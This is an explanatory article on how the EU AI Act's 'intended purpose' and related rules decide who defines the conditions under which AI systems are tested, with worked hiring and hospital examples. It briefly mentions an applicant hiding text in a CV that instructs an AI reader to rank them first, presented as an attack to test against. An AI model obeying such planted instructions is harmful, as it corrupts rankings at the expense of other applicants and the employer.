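# Who defines the deployment context that regulators require AI to be tested against

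## Why a test result depends on the conditions chosen for it

Rules and guidance on artificial intelligence commonly call for organisations to test an AI system under conditions like those in which people will use it. These conditions, known as the deployment context, consist of the system's users and their tasks, the data and tools involved, the organisation around them and the wider surroundings. A tester can describe the context on one page for a program that looks for fractures in hospital X-rays, but a chat assistant that responds to almost any request has too many possible uses for that. Somebody has to choose which uses to test, and much of the result depends on that choice.

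Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, and most of them use it to draft emails or summarise documents. After a few months, human resources staff start pasting in job applications and asking which of two candidates looks stronger. Nobody planned this use, and management doesn't know about it. If the assistant is bad at comparing candidates, who should have tested it for that?

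Everyone involved has a decent excuse. The firm that trained the underlying model could not foresee every use in every company. The firm that built the assistant (often the same one) was selling a writing and research tool. The company bought a finished product and assumed that somebody had checked it, and the HR employees are not testers. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi considered nearly the same case, a hypothetical in which an employee screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft's terms forbid it. He concluded that without clear guidance "the argument could go both ways" on whether the supplier or the user should carry the main legal burden.

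### The parties and what they supply

A developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds an AI model or system, or has it built, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the deployer is the company, and the person in HR is one of its users. Both definitions follow the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, whose legal definitions are listed in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

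A general-purpose model can competently perform many distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A general-purpose system is a product built on such a model that still serves many purposes, such as a chat assistant. The assistant comes with standing instructions, a search function and perhaps a connection to the company's files, while the bare model has none of these, so a test score for one can't be taken as a score for the other. More firms may also be involved than the example suggests. EU law calls a firm that builds a system around a model a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or someone else's.

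An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with tools, with limited human direction. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 is specific to agents, but the Act still covers them because its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" in an annex of technology codes that inspection bodies will use when they apply for authorisation, where it is listed under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

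### Why agents widen the problem

Suppose the company now upgrades the assistant so that it can open the applicant database, search the web, send email and book interviews. An HR employee asks it to find the five best people for a post and invite them, and the assistant itself picks which records to open and in what order.

A person read the older assistant's answer before it affected an applicant, but the agent can turn a bad ranking into a batch of rejection emails before anyone has read it. The agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can reach are now part of the deployment context, and a test that ignores them doesn't test the agent as it will be used. Two agents can run on the same model and still differ greatly in the damage they can do if one may only read the database and the other may also send messages.

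This quickly makes the list of possible contexts very long. Ten optional tools, each switched on or off, give 1,024 configurations, even before counting differences in the data they return. The length of a task also matters. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time (an invented figure), mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the outcome, it completes a twenty-step task only about 67% of the time. Results also depend on other people in the environment. An applicant can hide a line of text in a CV that instructs any AI reading it to rank that applicant first, and a tester who uses only honest CVs won't find out how the agent responds.

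### The weighting formula

Underneath all this is a weighted average. Divide everything people do with a system into contexts, and call any one of them *c*. Let *p(c)* be the share of use that falls in that context, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let *a(c)* be the system's accuracy there. Then:

expected performance = Σ *p(c)* × *a(c)*, summed over all contexts *c*

The figures below are invented. For applicants, "accuracy" means how often the assistant, choosing between two candidates, picks the one a panel of experienced recruiters would. Random guessing would score 0.50, so 0.60 is poor.

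| Context | Accuracy | Share of the test | Share of actual use in HR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting and summarising text | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Answering questions about company policy | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Comparing job applicants | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Expected performance | | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The assistant's overall accuracy is 0.76 + 0.12 + 0.03, or 91%, in the test and 0.19 + 0.24 + 0.30, or 73%, in the HR department. Its error rate is three times as high in the HR department, 27 in 100 compared with 9 in 100, although the assistant is identical in both columns and the tester measured every accuracy correctly.

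Whoever defines the context chooses the weights. With these three accuracies, different weights can produce any headline figure from 60% to 95%, and each would be accurate for some mix of use. EU law settles whose mix counts, partly by defining a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider states.

Whoever defines the context also chooses the list, and this is probably the more consequential choice. Strike the applicants from the test, rescale the other two shares so that they add up to 1 again, and the result rises to about 93%. A developer that publishes accuracy for each context separately lets a customer redo the sum with its own shares, which solves much of the problem with weights. It does nothing for a context that nobody tested. (It also assumes that the customer knows its own shares. In the example, management has no idea that the third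 row exists.)

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the contexts. The 0.60 for applicants could be the average of 0.75 on CVs from local schools and employers and 0.45 on an equal number of CVs with foreign qualifications. The assistant would then do worse than chance on the second group, but testing would reveal this only if someone thought to separate the two groups.

### What the average leaves out

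The formula counts every error as equally bad, although a wrong comparison of candidates can deprive somebody of a job, while a clumsy sentence in an email wastes only a minute. The AI Act's definition of risk accounts for this difference by combining the probability of harm with its severity. To match that definition, one can multiply each context's share by its error rate and by the harm a typical error does there, then add the results.

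That changes which contexts deserve a tester's attention. A use that makes up one request in a thousand, where the system is wrong half the time, lowers average accuracy by at most 0.05 of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. But if an error there does a thousand times the harm of an ordinary one, that use contributes 0.5 units of expected harm per request, against 0.09 for all the ordinary errors in the 91% test. A test drawn in proportion to use would contain only about one such case in every thousand, far too few to measure anything. Testers therefore have to seek out rare and severe cases deliberately, which again requires someone to list them first.

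The formula also treats *p* and *a* as fixed, but people adapt to how the system performs. HR employees who get a few plausible answers will bring the assistant more applications, and harder ones. They may stop reading the CVs themselves, so errors that a person used to catch now go through. But after one embarrassing mistake, a department may drop the tool or learn to ask it better questions. The mix of use after six months therefore depends partly on how the system performed during that time, and no test before release can observe it.

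Who bears the errors also matters. If many employers use the same assistant and it undervalues a certain kind of career, the same applicants lose out at one company after another. This is much worse for those applicants than if the mistakes fell at random, even though average accuracy would be no lower.

### Which texts bind, and whom

The law may not have required anybody to test the HR use, even if somebody should have. In the United States, much of the relevant guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and standards but is not a regulator. NIST asks each organisation to name its own context, and an organisation can ignore this guidance without breaking the law.

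The AI Act is binding law that applies to providers anywhere in the world who place systems or models on the EU market, and to deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it. For example, it covers a company in Chicago that uses AI to rank applicants for its Dublin office. The Act's duties start at different times, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the dates that matter most for testing.

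| Text | Whom it binds | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST guidance on AI | Nobody; it is voluntary | No legal date |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of the models | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

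High-risk systems are those that must meet the Act's strictest system requirements. Recruitment is a standard case, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

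The Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were behind schedule and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. For now, the high-risk chapter does not require the developer or the company to test how the assistant compares applicants. Other law, such as data protection law, still applies to the hiring.

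Even in December 2027 the duties may not apply to this assistant. A system already on the market by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit lawfully sold beforehand extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers update general-purpose assistants so often that few will keep the same design for long, but it is harder to say how many of those updates amount to a significant change.

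The rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and the Commission can now enforce them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers also cover the models that agents run on, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through the products built on those models. The Commission reports that it spent the year before enforcement in technical talks with these firms. All these duties fall on the model's provider, and none requires it to find out how well the assistant ranks applicants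 in one customer's HR department.

Supervision is divided in a similar way. When the same corporate group makes both the model and the assistant, the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over the assistant, except in areas such as those with their own sectoral supervisor. The national authority still supervises the company whose HR staff use the assistant.

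## EU law makes the provider's stated purpose the test condition

From 2 December 2027, a company that launches recruitment AI in the EU will have to test it first, and almost every part of the test will follow from a description that the company writes. The AI Act calls this description the intended purpose. Article 3(12), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, defines it as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. A claim on a sales page therefore forms part of the purpose, even if the manual doesn't mention it.

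The Act requires the provider to run the tests and also lets the provider, rather than a regulator or the customer, define the deployment context that the tests must match.

### From the purpose to the test

The work starts with risk. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose. It takes measures against them until the remaining risk is acceptable. (Article 9 doesn't name who judges that, so in practice the provider judges first.)

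The provider must then test the system before it goes on sale, to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider sets the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, and both must suit that purpose. A metric is what the test measures, such as the share of correct rankings, and a probabilistic threshold is presumably a pass mark that allows for chance. Setting both in advance prevents a provider from taking many measurements and reporting only the best one. The Act sets no pass marks itself, though harmonised standards may add some detail. It permits tests in real-world conditions but doesn't require them, so a provider may be able to skip them.

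Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all "in view of the intended purpose". The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system, to the extent that the purpose requires it. The intended purpose determines which contexts get a row in the table for the weighted average above.

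Finally, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use, together with the metric. A declared figure of "88% accurate" applies to the users, places and tasks in the provider's stated purpose, and may be a poor guide to accuracy for any others.

The Act goes beyond the stated purpose in one respect, by requiring the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks that could emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as under proper use. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition includes misuse without malice, such as a busy employee taking a shortcut.

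How much the provider must then do about misuse risks is less clear. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which mentions only use in line with the intended purpose. Article 9(5), however, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, which includes misuse. The broader reading seems better, because the instructions must warn of misuse risks and Article 14 requires human oversight to target them too.

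Even on that reading, the provider does not have to show that the system is accurate when somebody misuses it. Article 9(3) also limits the risks the provider must address to those it can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. For some kinds of misuse, a warning in the manual may be enough.

### A CV-ranking tool for shop jobs

Suppose a provider builds a tool that ranks applications for entry-level shop jobs for employers. The tool would almost certainly count as high-risk under the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026.

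Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, but the shop tool would not qualify under the draft, even if a store manager made the final choice. Scoring or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of one person's case goes beyond preparation. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt either, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone would do a job.

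So the provider has to test the system, and it states that the purpose is to rank applications in English for sales-floor and stockroom jobs in Irish supermarkets. It also specifies that the jobs require no experience and that the rankings are for store managers, who make the final decision.

Each phrase adds something to the test. "No experience needed" brings in CVs from school leavers with no work history and from people returning to work after years of caring for children. Some applicants will be under 18, and Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm them. "Store managers" matters because Article 9(5) requires the provider to consider the experience and training it can expect of the deployer. A trial with professional recruiters could miss mistakes made by a manager who fits hiring around other work. The provider must also examine its data for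 biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

The provider then needs a metric and a threshold. Suppose it measures how often the tool and a panel of experienced store managers prefer the same applicant out of two. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this agreement rate must be above 80%. (These figures are invented.) If the tool agrees with the panel on 85% of 400 independent pairs, the interval runs from about 81.5% to 88.5%, so the tool passes.

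But if only 40 of those pairs involve applicants under 18, the same 85% agreement in that group gives an interval from about 74% to 96%, which is too wide to establish a pass. The provider would need roughly 200 such pairs. Article 9 doesn't expressly require a separate threshold for each group, and the instructions need to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The result therefore depends largely on which groups the provider decides to count separately. The provider also chooses the metric, and another version of the tool might have scored best if the provider had measured which recruits were still in the job six months later.

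The table sorts some possible uses and events under this purpose. The classifications are one interpretation of the articles, and a regulator could classify some items differently.

| What happens | Where it falls | What the provider has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manager in Cork ranks applicants for a stockroom job | Intended purpose | Test against the thresholds with representative data, and declare the accuracy |
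| A manager rejects everyone below tenth place unread | Foreseeable misuse | Evaluate the risk and reduce it where reasonable |
| The same store ranks candidates for assistant manager | Probably foreseeable misuse | Evaluate the risk and reduce it where reasonable |
| An applicant hides text in a CV to manipulate the ranking | Attack by an outsider, under Article 15 | Make the system resilient to such attempts |
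| A bank in Lisbon ranks graduate trainees | Probably neither purpose nor foreseeable misuse | Nothing specific to that use |

A narrowly worded purpose saves the provider a lot of work. The provider doesn't need CVs in Polish or Portuguese, data on pharmacists or head-office staff, or a panel of managers from Spain. Most of this is sensible, since a provider shouldn't have to prove that a tool for hiring supermarket staff can also select bank trainees.

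A provider can also word the purpose to avoid a poor test result. If the tool does badly on foreign school certificates, the provider could add "for applicants with Irish qualifications" to the purpose, and applicants with foreign certificates would drop out of the performance test. Store managers would still receive their CVs and run them through the tool. That would be foreseeable misuse, which the provider might address with a warning instead of a measured result. An authority could object that the restriction itself endangers fundamental rights, which Article 9 covers, and that objection looks strong.

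Providers have reason to avoid narrow wording, because a narrower purpose means fewer customers and because sales material counts as much as the manual in defining the purpose. If a provider promises on its website to help with hiring "from the shop floor to head office", head-office jobs are part of the purpose and the provider has to test for them.

A provider can also change what the tool does. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, lists as exempt a system that organises CVs into a searchable database for recruiters and one that schedules interviews. A system that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker falls outside the recruitment category altogether, because the job-seeker controls it and the employer never sees the result. That system could run on the same matching model as the shop tool. A provider that relies on an exemption must still document its reasoning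 before launch and register the system in an EU database.

### Products that their sellers present as good for everything

Unlike the shop tool, the office assistant in the earlier example, which HR staff started using to compare applicants, has no purpose that can be stated in a sentence. Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the general chapter of the European Commission's draft cover this kind of product.

Providers should state unambiguously which uses they envisage. If their materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The provider makes the assessment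 itself, under the supervision of national authorities.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It warns that rebutting this presumption may be hard, and notes that many providers openly advertise their products for human resources and recruitment. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) takes a similar view of the whole draft, concluding from its examples that the Commission means to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

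Under the draft, the same assistant can be high-risk or not depending on how its provider presents it. If the website shows a recruiter shortlisting candidates, the assistant is high-risk even if the terms of service forbid that use. If the website promises help "for every team" without mentioning hiring, and only the terms ban recruitment use, the assistant is probably still high-risk because the limit is not consistent across the materials, although the provider could argue that it never promoted the use. If every document, advertisement and demonstration excludes recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk, even if half its customers use it to rank applicants.

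It is debatable whether paragraph 12 fits the Act. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, as paragraph 10 of the draft acknowledges, yet paragraph 12 treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to include it. A provider could argue before the Court of Justice that Article 3(12) covers uses the provider specified, and that failing to exclude a use doesn't specify it. The Commission could reply that "works for any task" specifies every task, including hiring. That reply is persuasive when the seller really does promise that the product can do everything, but weaker when the seller has only failed to list what the product isn't for.

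Deciding what to test an assistant on is harder than classifying it. Annex III contains eight areas and, counting critical infrastructure as one, 25 use cases, from exam grading to asylum applications. If the Commission deems an assistant's purpose to include some or all of them, Article 10 requires data that reflect the specific setting of use, but the provider has never named a setting, such as the countries, jobs or applicants involved. The draft leaves this question open because it covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves.

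Most providers will probably prefer the third way of selling, which is cheaper than preparing 25 sets of tests. The duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse is in Article 9, which applies only to high-risk systems. A provider that consistently excludes recruitment therefore avoids both the performance tests for recruitment and the duty to consider what happens when customers ignore the exclusion. Article 9 requires the shop tool's provider to consider misuse by store managers, but does not require the assistant's provider to consider misuse, even though the assistant may rank far more applicants.

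A provider could also build the assistant to refuse requests to rank applicants. Paragraph 12 covers what providers write and how they present their products, but has no rule on technical blocks. A working block would make the high-risk use less feasible, which ought to help the provider's case. It would also protect applicants better than a paragraph in the terms of service, so the final guidelines would be better if they mentioned such blocks.

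### Several agents, one system

Splitting a product into parts might seem to be another way to avoid the requirements. An employer could use four agents: one turns CVs into structured records, one checks professional certificates against an official register, one scores the applicants and one books interviews. Taken alone, three of the four resemble the Commission's examples of exempt systems.

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft would close this route by treating several AI systems as a single system for classification when they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 90, a component that would qualify for an exemption on its own loses it inside such a combination. Procedural functions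 keep their exemption only if they are genuinely separable and do not feed the outputs that influence the decision.

In the example, the agent that prepares the records belongs to the high-risk system because it feeds the scoring agent. The certificate checker also belongs if its result affects the score. The booking agent can stay outside the system as long as it only arranges times for people a manager has chosen, but not if it invites the five highest scorers by itself, because it is then helping to select people.

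This matters for testing because the combined system can fail even when each part passes its own test. Suppose the first agent omits a previous job from 2% of CVs in the usual local layout and from 20% of CVs in unfamiliar foreign layouts (invented figures). A tester who gives the scoring agent clean records will find nothing wrong with it. Only a test that starts with the original CVs will reveal that applicants with foreign layouts lose marks for experience they have. If the combination is the high-risk system, the duty to test applies to it as a whole.

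Lawyers have mostly approved of the rule or noted it without complaint. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* presents it as a guard against circumvention, and Horion, a practitioner quoted by Pinsent Masons, called it "a particularly helpful signal" given the spread of agentic AI.

This approach works best when one company designs the whole chain. If an employer buys the four agents from four suppliers and connects them, paragraph 75 makes the result one system but doesn't identify its provider, and each supplier can truthfully say it never intended the combination. The word "intended" is also hard to apply to agents that choose their own tools. An office agent given a pile of CVs might find and use an outside scoring service, although nobody planned a recruitment system. Regulatory thinking on agents is still preliminary, according to the European Commission's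 *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*.

### The consultation, and what the draft leaves unanswered

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue these guidelines, but even the draft came more than three months after that date. The consultation, first due to close on 23 June, ran until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not done so by early December, so paragraph 12 remains a proposal. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, still expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, and advises any provider that departs from it to keep a record of its reasons.

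The strongest industry objection came from the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Its reply to the Commission's questionnaire, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". That overstates the effect, since an assistant that consistently excludes high-risk uses can still write emails, code and reports without becoming high-risk. Sellers could no longer offer a product for every use and still keep it out of the high-risk category.

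BSA also wants contractual limits to count, with examples of when they suffice. Under the draft, they count if the rest of the provider's material agrees with them, but the general chapter gives no example of a general-purpose product that meets this condition. BSA's proposal is less strict, because it would exempt a system that the provider clearly presents as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. But a provider that says its system is "not designed for hiring" hasn't told customers not to use it for hiring, and almost every provider of a general-purpose assistant could say the same.

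BSA's third argument is that providers may be unable to see what customers do with a general-purpose system, so a customer that chooses it for a high-risk use should carry the responsibility. According to paragraph 14 of the draft, a customer can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose under Article 25. This applies only if the system was not already high-risk. Once paragraph 12 has put recruitment inside the assistant's purpose, a customer who uses it to rank applicants has not changed that purpose. Whether the duties stay with the supplier or move to the employer can therefore depend on how the supplier advertised the system, even when the same HR department uses it in the same way. The general chapter offers no answer to the provider's lack of visibility.

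Smaller developers had a different worry. ACT | The App Association's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asks the Commission to confirm that classification depends on a product's stated purpose, not on what the underlying model could theoretically do. For example, a two-person firm that builds a recipe app on a large model does not want the app classified as high-risk because the model can also rank job applicants. The draft addresses this concern fairly well. Under paragraph 77, a system whose purpose includes no listed use can't be high-risk under Annex III, and the passage about capabilities in paragraph 12 concerns systems presented in broad terms. ACT | The App Association also requested practical guidance on how small firms should document their products' limits. The draft requires clear, concrete and coherent descriptions and refers doubtful cases to a help desk,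 but it provides no sample wording.

The digital rights group CDT Europe considered the same gap from the perspective of the people affected. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the group notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk once deployed, even if the original provider never intended it. It wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. ACT asked for the same clarification, and for assurances that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning would not transfer those responsibilities. The draft lists the situations in which duties can shift but leaves the details to separate guidelines on Article 25, which the Commission is still preparing.

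CDT Europe also argues that several of the draft's exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III, including those in educational assessment, welfare administration and migration management. Industry mostly fears that the list of high-risk uses will cover ordinary products, while CDT Europe fears that it will miss harmful ones. Both could be right, because a test based on the seller's description can cover a harmless product that was carelessly advertised and miss a dangerous use that the seller has disclaimed.

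## When a deployer or an agent changes the purpose

The provider describes and tests the shop tool before the first sale, but a supermarket that buys it can change the settings, feed it new data or use it for tasks the provider did not intend. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, some of these changes make the supermarket the provider, with a provider's duty to test. The article applies to distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party. For recruitment, it has no practical effect until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

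The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official online edition of the amended text, lists three ways someone other than the original supplier can become the provider of a high-risk system. The first is rebranding. For example, a recruitment agency that puts its own name on a high-risk tool becomes the provider, although the agency and the original supplier can allocate the duties differently by contract. The second is substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The third is changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

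In each case, the original supplier stops being the provider of that specific system, though it normally has to help the new provider. The new provider states the intended purpose, so it takes over the choice of test conditions along with the duty to test.

### The first assessment as a baseline

Article 3(23), quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A conformity assessment shows, before sale or use, that a high-risk system meets those requirements. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this assessment themselves.

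The same change can therefore be substantial for one product and not for another. Suppose two vendors sell identical hiring tools, and their customers retrain them every January on the previous year's applications. One vendor planned for this in its assessment and set limits on how much accuracy may change, so its customers can retrain within those limits. The other vendor never mentioned retraining, so its customers may become providers if they retrain.

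Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers, because it determines who has to reassess the system later. A broad assessment costs the vendor more at the start, while a narrow one requires less testing but means that a customer that goes beyond its scope may become the provider in the vendor's place.

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents. Microsoft sells the kind of assistant the paper discusses.

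The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product safety law. Schnurr explains that under the Commission's non-binding *Blue Guide* to that law, a modification is substantial if it changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and if it creates a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation likewise requires a new hazard or an increased risk. Article 3(23) of the AI Act requires only that compliance "is affected", without specifying by how much or in which direction. Read literally, it might include an update that makes a hiring tool fairer.

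After a substantial modification, the system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The *Blue Guide* does not require repeating tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This rule is easier to apply to a machine than to a trained model. An engineer who replaces a saw's guard can be fairly sure that the motor still works the same way, but retraining a model to read school certificates better may also change how it ranks people without certificates.

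### A hiring tool after the sale

Schnurr's first case is much like the shop tool. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would suit the post. The vendor never trained or validated the model on such records. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider, unless the vendor's assessment anticipated them.

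The move to promotions would probably be enough on its own. Annex III lists decisions about existing workers separately from recruitment, and Schnurr assumes that a shift from one listed use to another is substantial. But if one store manager uses the tool once on two colleagues, that looks more like misuse, which the vendor should have foreseen. The Act doesn't specify how frequent or official such misuse must be before it becomes a new purpose.

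Schnurr then changes one thing at a time. The consequences in the table are partly inferences, since nobody has enforced these rules yet.

| Change | Likely provider afterwards | What needs testing again | What is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The retailer adds promotions, staff records and video analysis | The retailer | Promotion rankings, the new data and the video feature | Little, unless the vendor planned for some of it |
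| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises, with no technical change | The vendor or the retailer | Accuracy for the added jobs | How far a purpose can stretch within one Annex III use |
| The retailer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | The vendor, if its assessment covered retraining; otherwise perhaps the retailer | Accuracy for each group of applicants | How large a shift affects compliance |
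| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Probably the vendor, within the range it assessed | Rankings and shortlists under the new settings | Whether a vendor that offers a setting has foreseen every value of it |
| The vendor swaps the underlying model for a newer version | The vendor | Potentially the whole tool | Whether an assessment can plan for a model that does not exist yet |

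Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the tool scores experience and availability out of 100 and weights them equally. An experienced applicant with children scores 80 and 40, for an average of 60. A school leaver who can work any evening scores 40 and 90, for an average of 65, and ranks higher. If the retailer raises the weight on experience to 80%, the experienced applicant gets 72 and the school leaver 50. The code and training data are the same, but the vendor measured accuracy with equal weights, so its figure is weak evidence about the new ranking. The vendor could avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting the settings to the range it tested.

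A vendor that swaps the model remains the provider but may have to assess the tool again. Article 43(4) exempts a system that continues to learn after launch from reassessment if the vendor determined the changes in advance and documented them. Replacing the whole model doesn't fit that description well. In Schnurr's example, the new model significantly affects predictive accuracy, so the case for reassessment looks strong unless the vendor's original plan set out how it would test a replacement and what results it would accept.

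The boundary between a model and the system around it adds to the uncertainty. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes definitions that would separate the duties of model providers from those of system providers, but leaves open when a modification is large enough to create a new model.

A retailer may also choose how to adapt a model based on what the law counts as a change. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes deployers who adjust a model through text prompts instead of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). They can then argue that they never changed the system, even if the effect is the same. The wording of Article 3(23) gives this argument little support, because the definition depends on how a change affects compliance or purpose and doesn't mention technique. Schnurr's list of changes that may matter includes revised prompts, new tools, altered safety filters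 and different arrangements for human oversight. On that view, a retailer that stops asking managers to read the shortlisted CVs may need to reconsider its tests, even though the software is the same.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of six updates lowers the shop tool's 85% agreement with its panel by one point. The 400-pair test has a margin of about 3.5 points, so it would probably not detect any single drop, but the tool would end at 79%, below its pass mark. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodically checking whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, while weighing the extra work this would cause. For a hiring tool, a comparison with the original baseline seems worth that work, because comparing each version only with the previous one would never reveal the total loss.

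### One vendor's update, another vendor's error

Sometimes an update changes how another product performs. Schnurr describes a hospital that has connected four high-risk systems from four vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death within 30 days or major complications from surgery. System B uses that rating to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses A's rating to set its alarm limits, which are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk patients so that nurses don't face constant false alarms. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

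A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of A. But B and C may now receive ratings outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

This could hurt a patient. Suppose A labels patients high-risk above 10%, and it used to give a certain 80-year-old a risk of 12% but now, more accurately, gives 8%. The patient is now labelled low-risk, so C loosens the alarm limits. C's vendor tested those looser limits on patients whom the old version of A rated low-risk, and suppose most of them were younger. The looser limits may miss signs that an elderly patient is deteriorating, and D may then recommend an early discharge based on C's reassuring estimate. Making A more accurate has made C's alarm worse,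 even though nobody changed C.

The law does not clearly require anyone to retest the chain. A's vendor stayed within its plan, C's vendor may not know about the update, and the hospital connected the systems but did not alter them. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked systems as one, but that rule appears in the part on Annex III, and medical devices fall under Annex I. Even if the chain counted as one system, someone would still have to be its provider.

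The hospital is in the best position to notice the problem. Before accepting A's update, it could run the old and new versions side by side and count how many patients move between risk groups. If many do, it could ask C's vendor whether the old alarm limits are still valid.

### A general-purpose assistant has no baseline

In the hiring and hospital cases, somebody can compare the changed system with an earlier assessment. A general-purpose assistant that was never high-risk has no assessment to compare against, because its seller never had to define a recruitment purpose, choose applicants for a test or set a pass mark. Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with three uses of the same kind of assistant.

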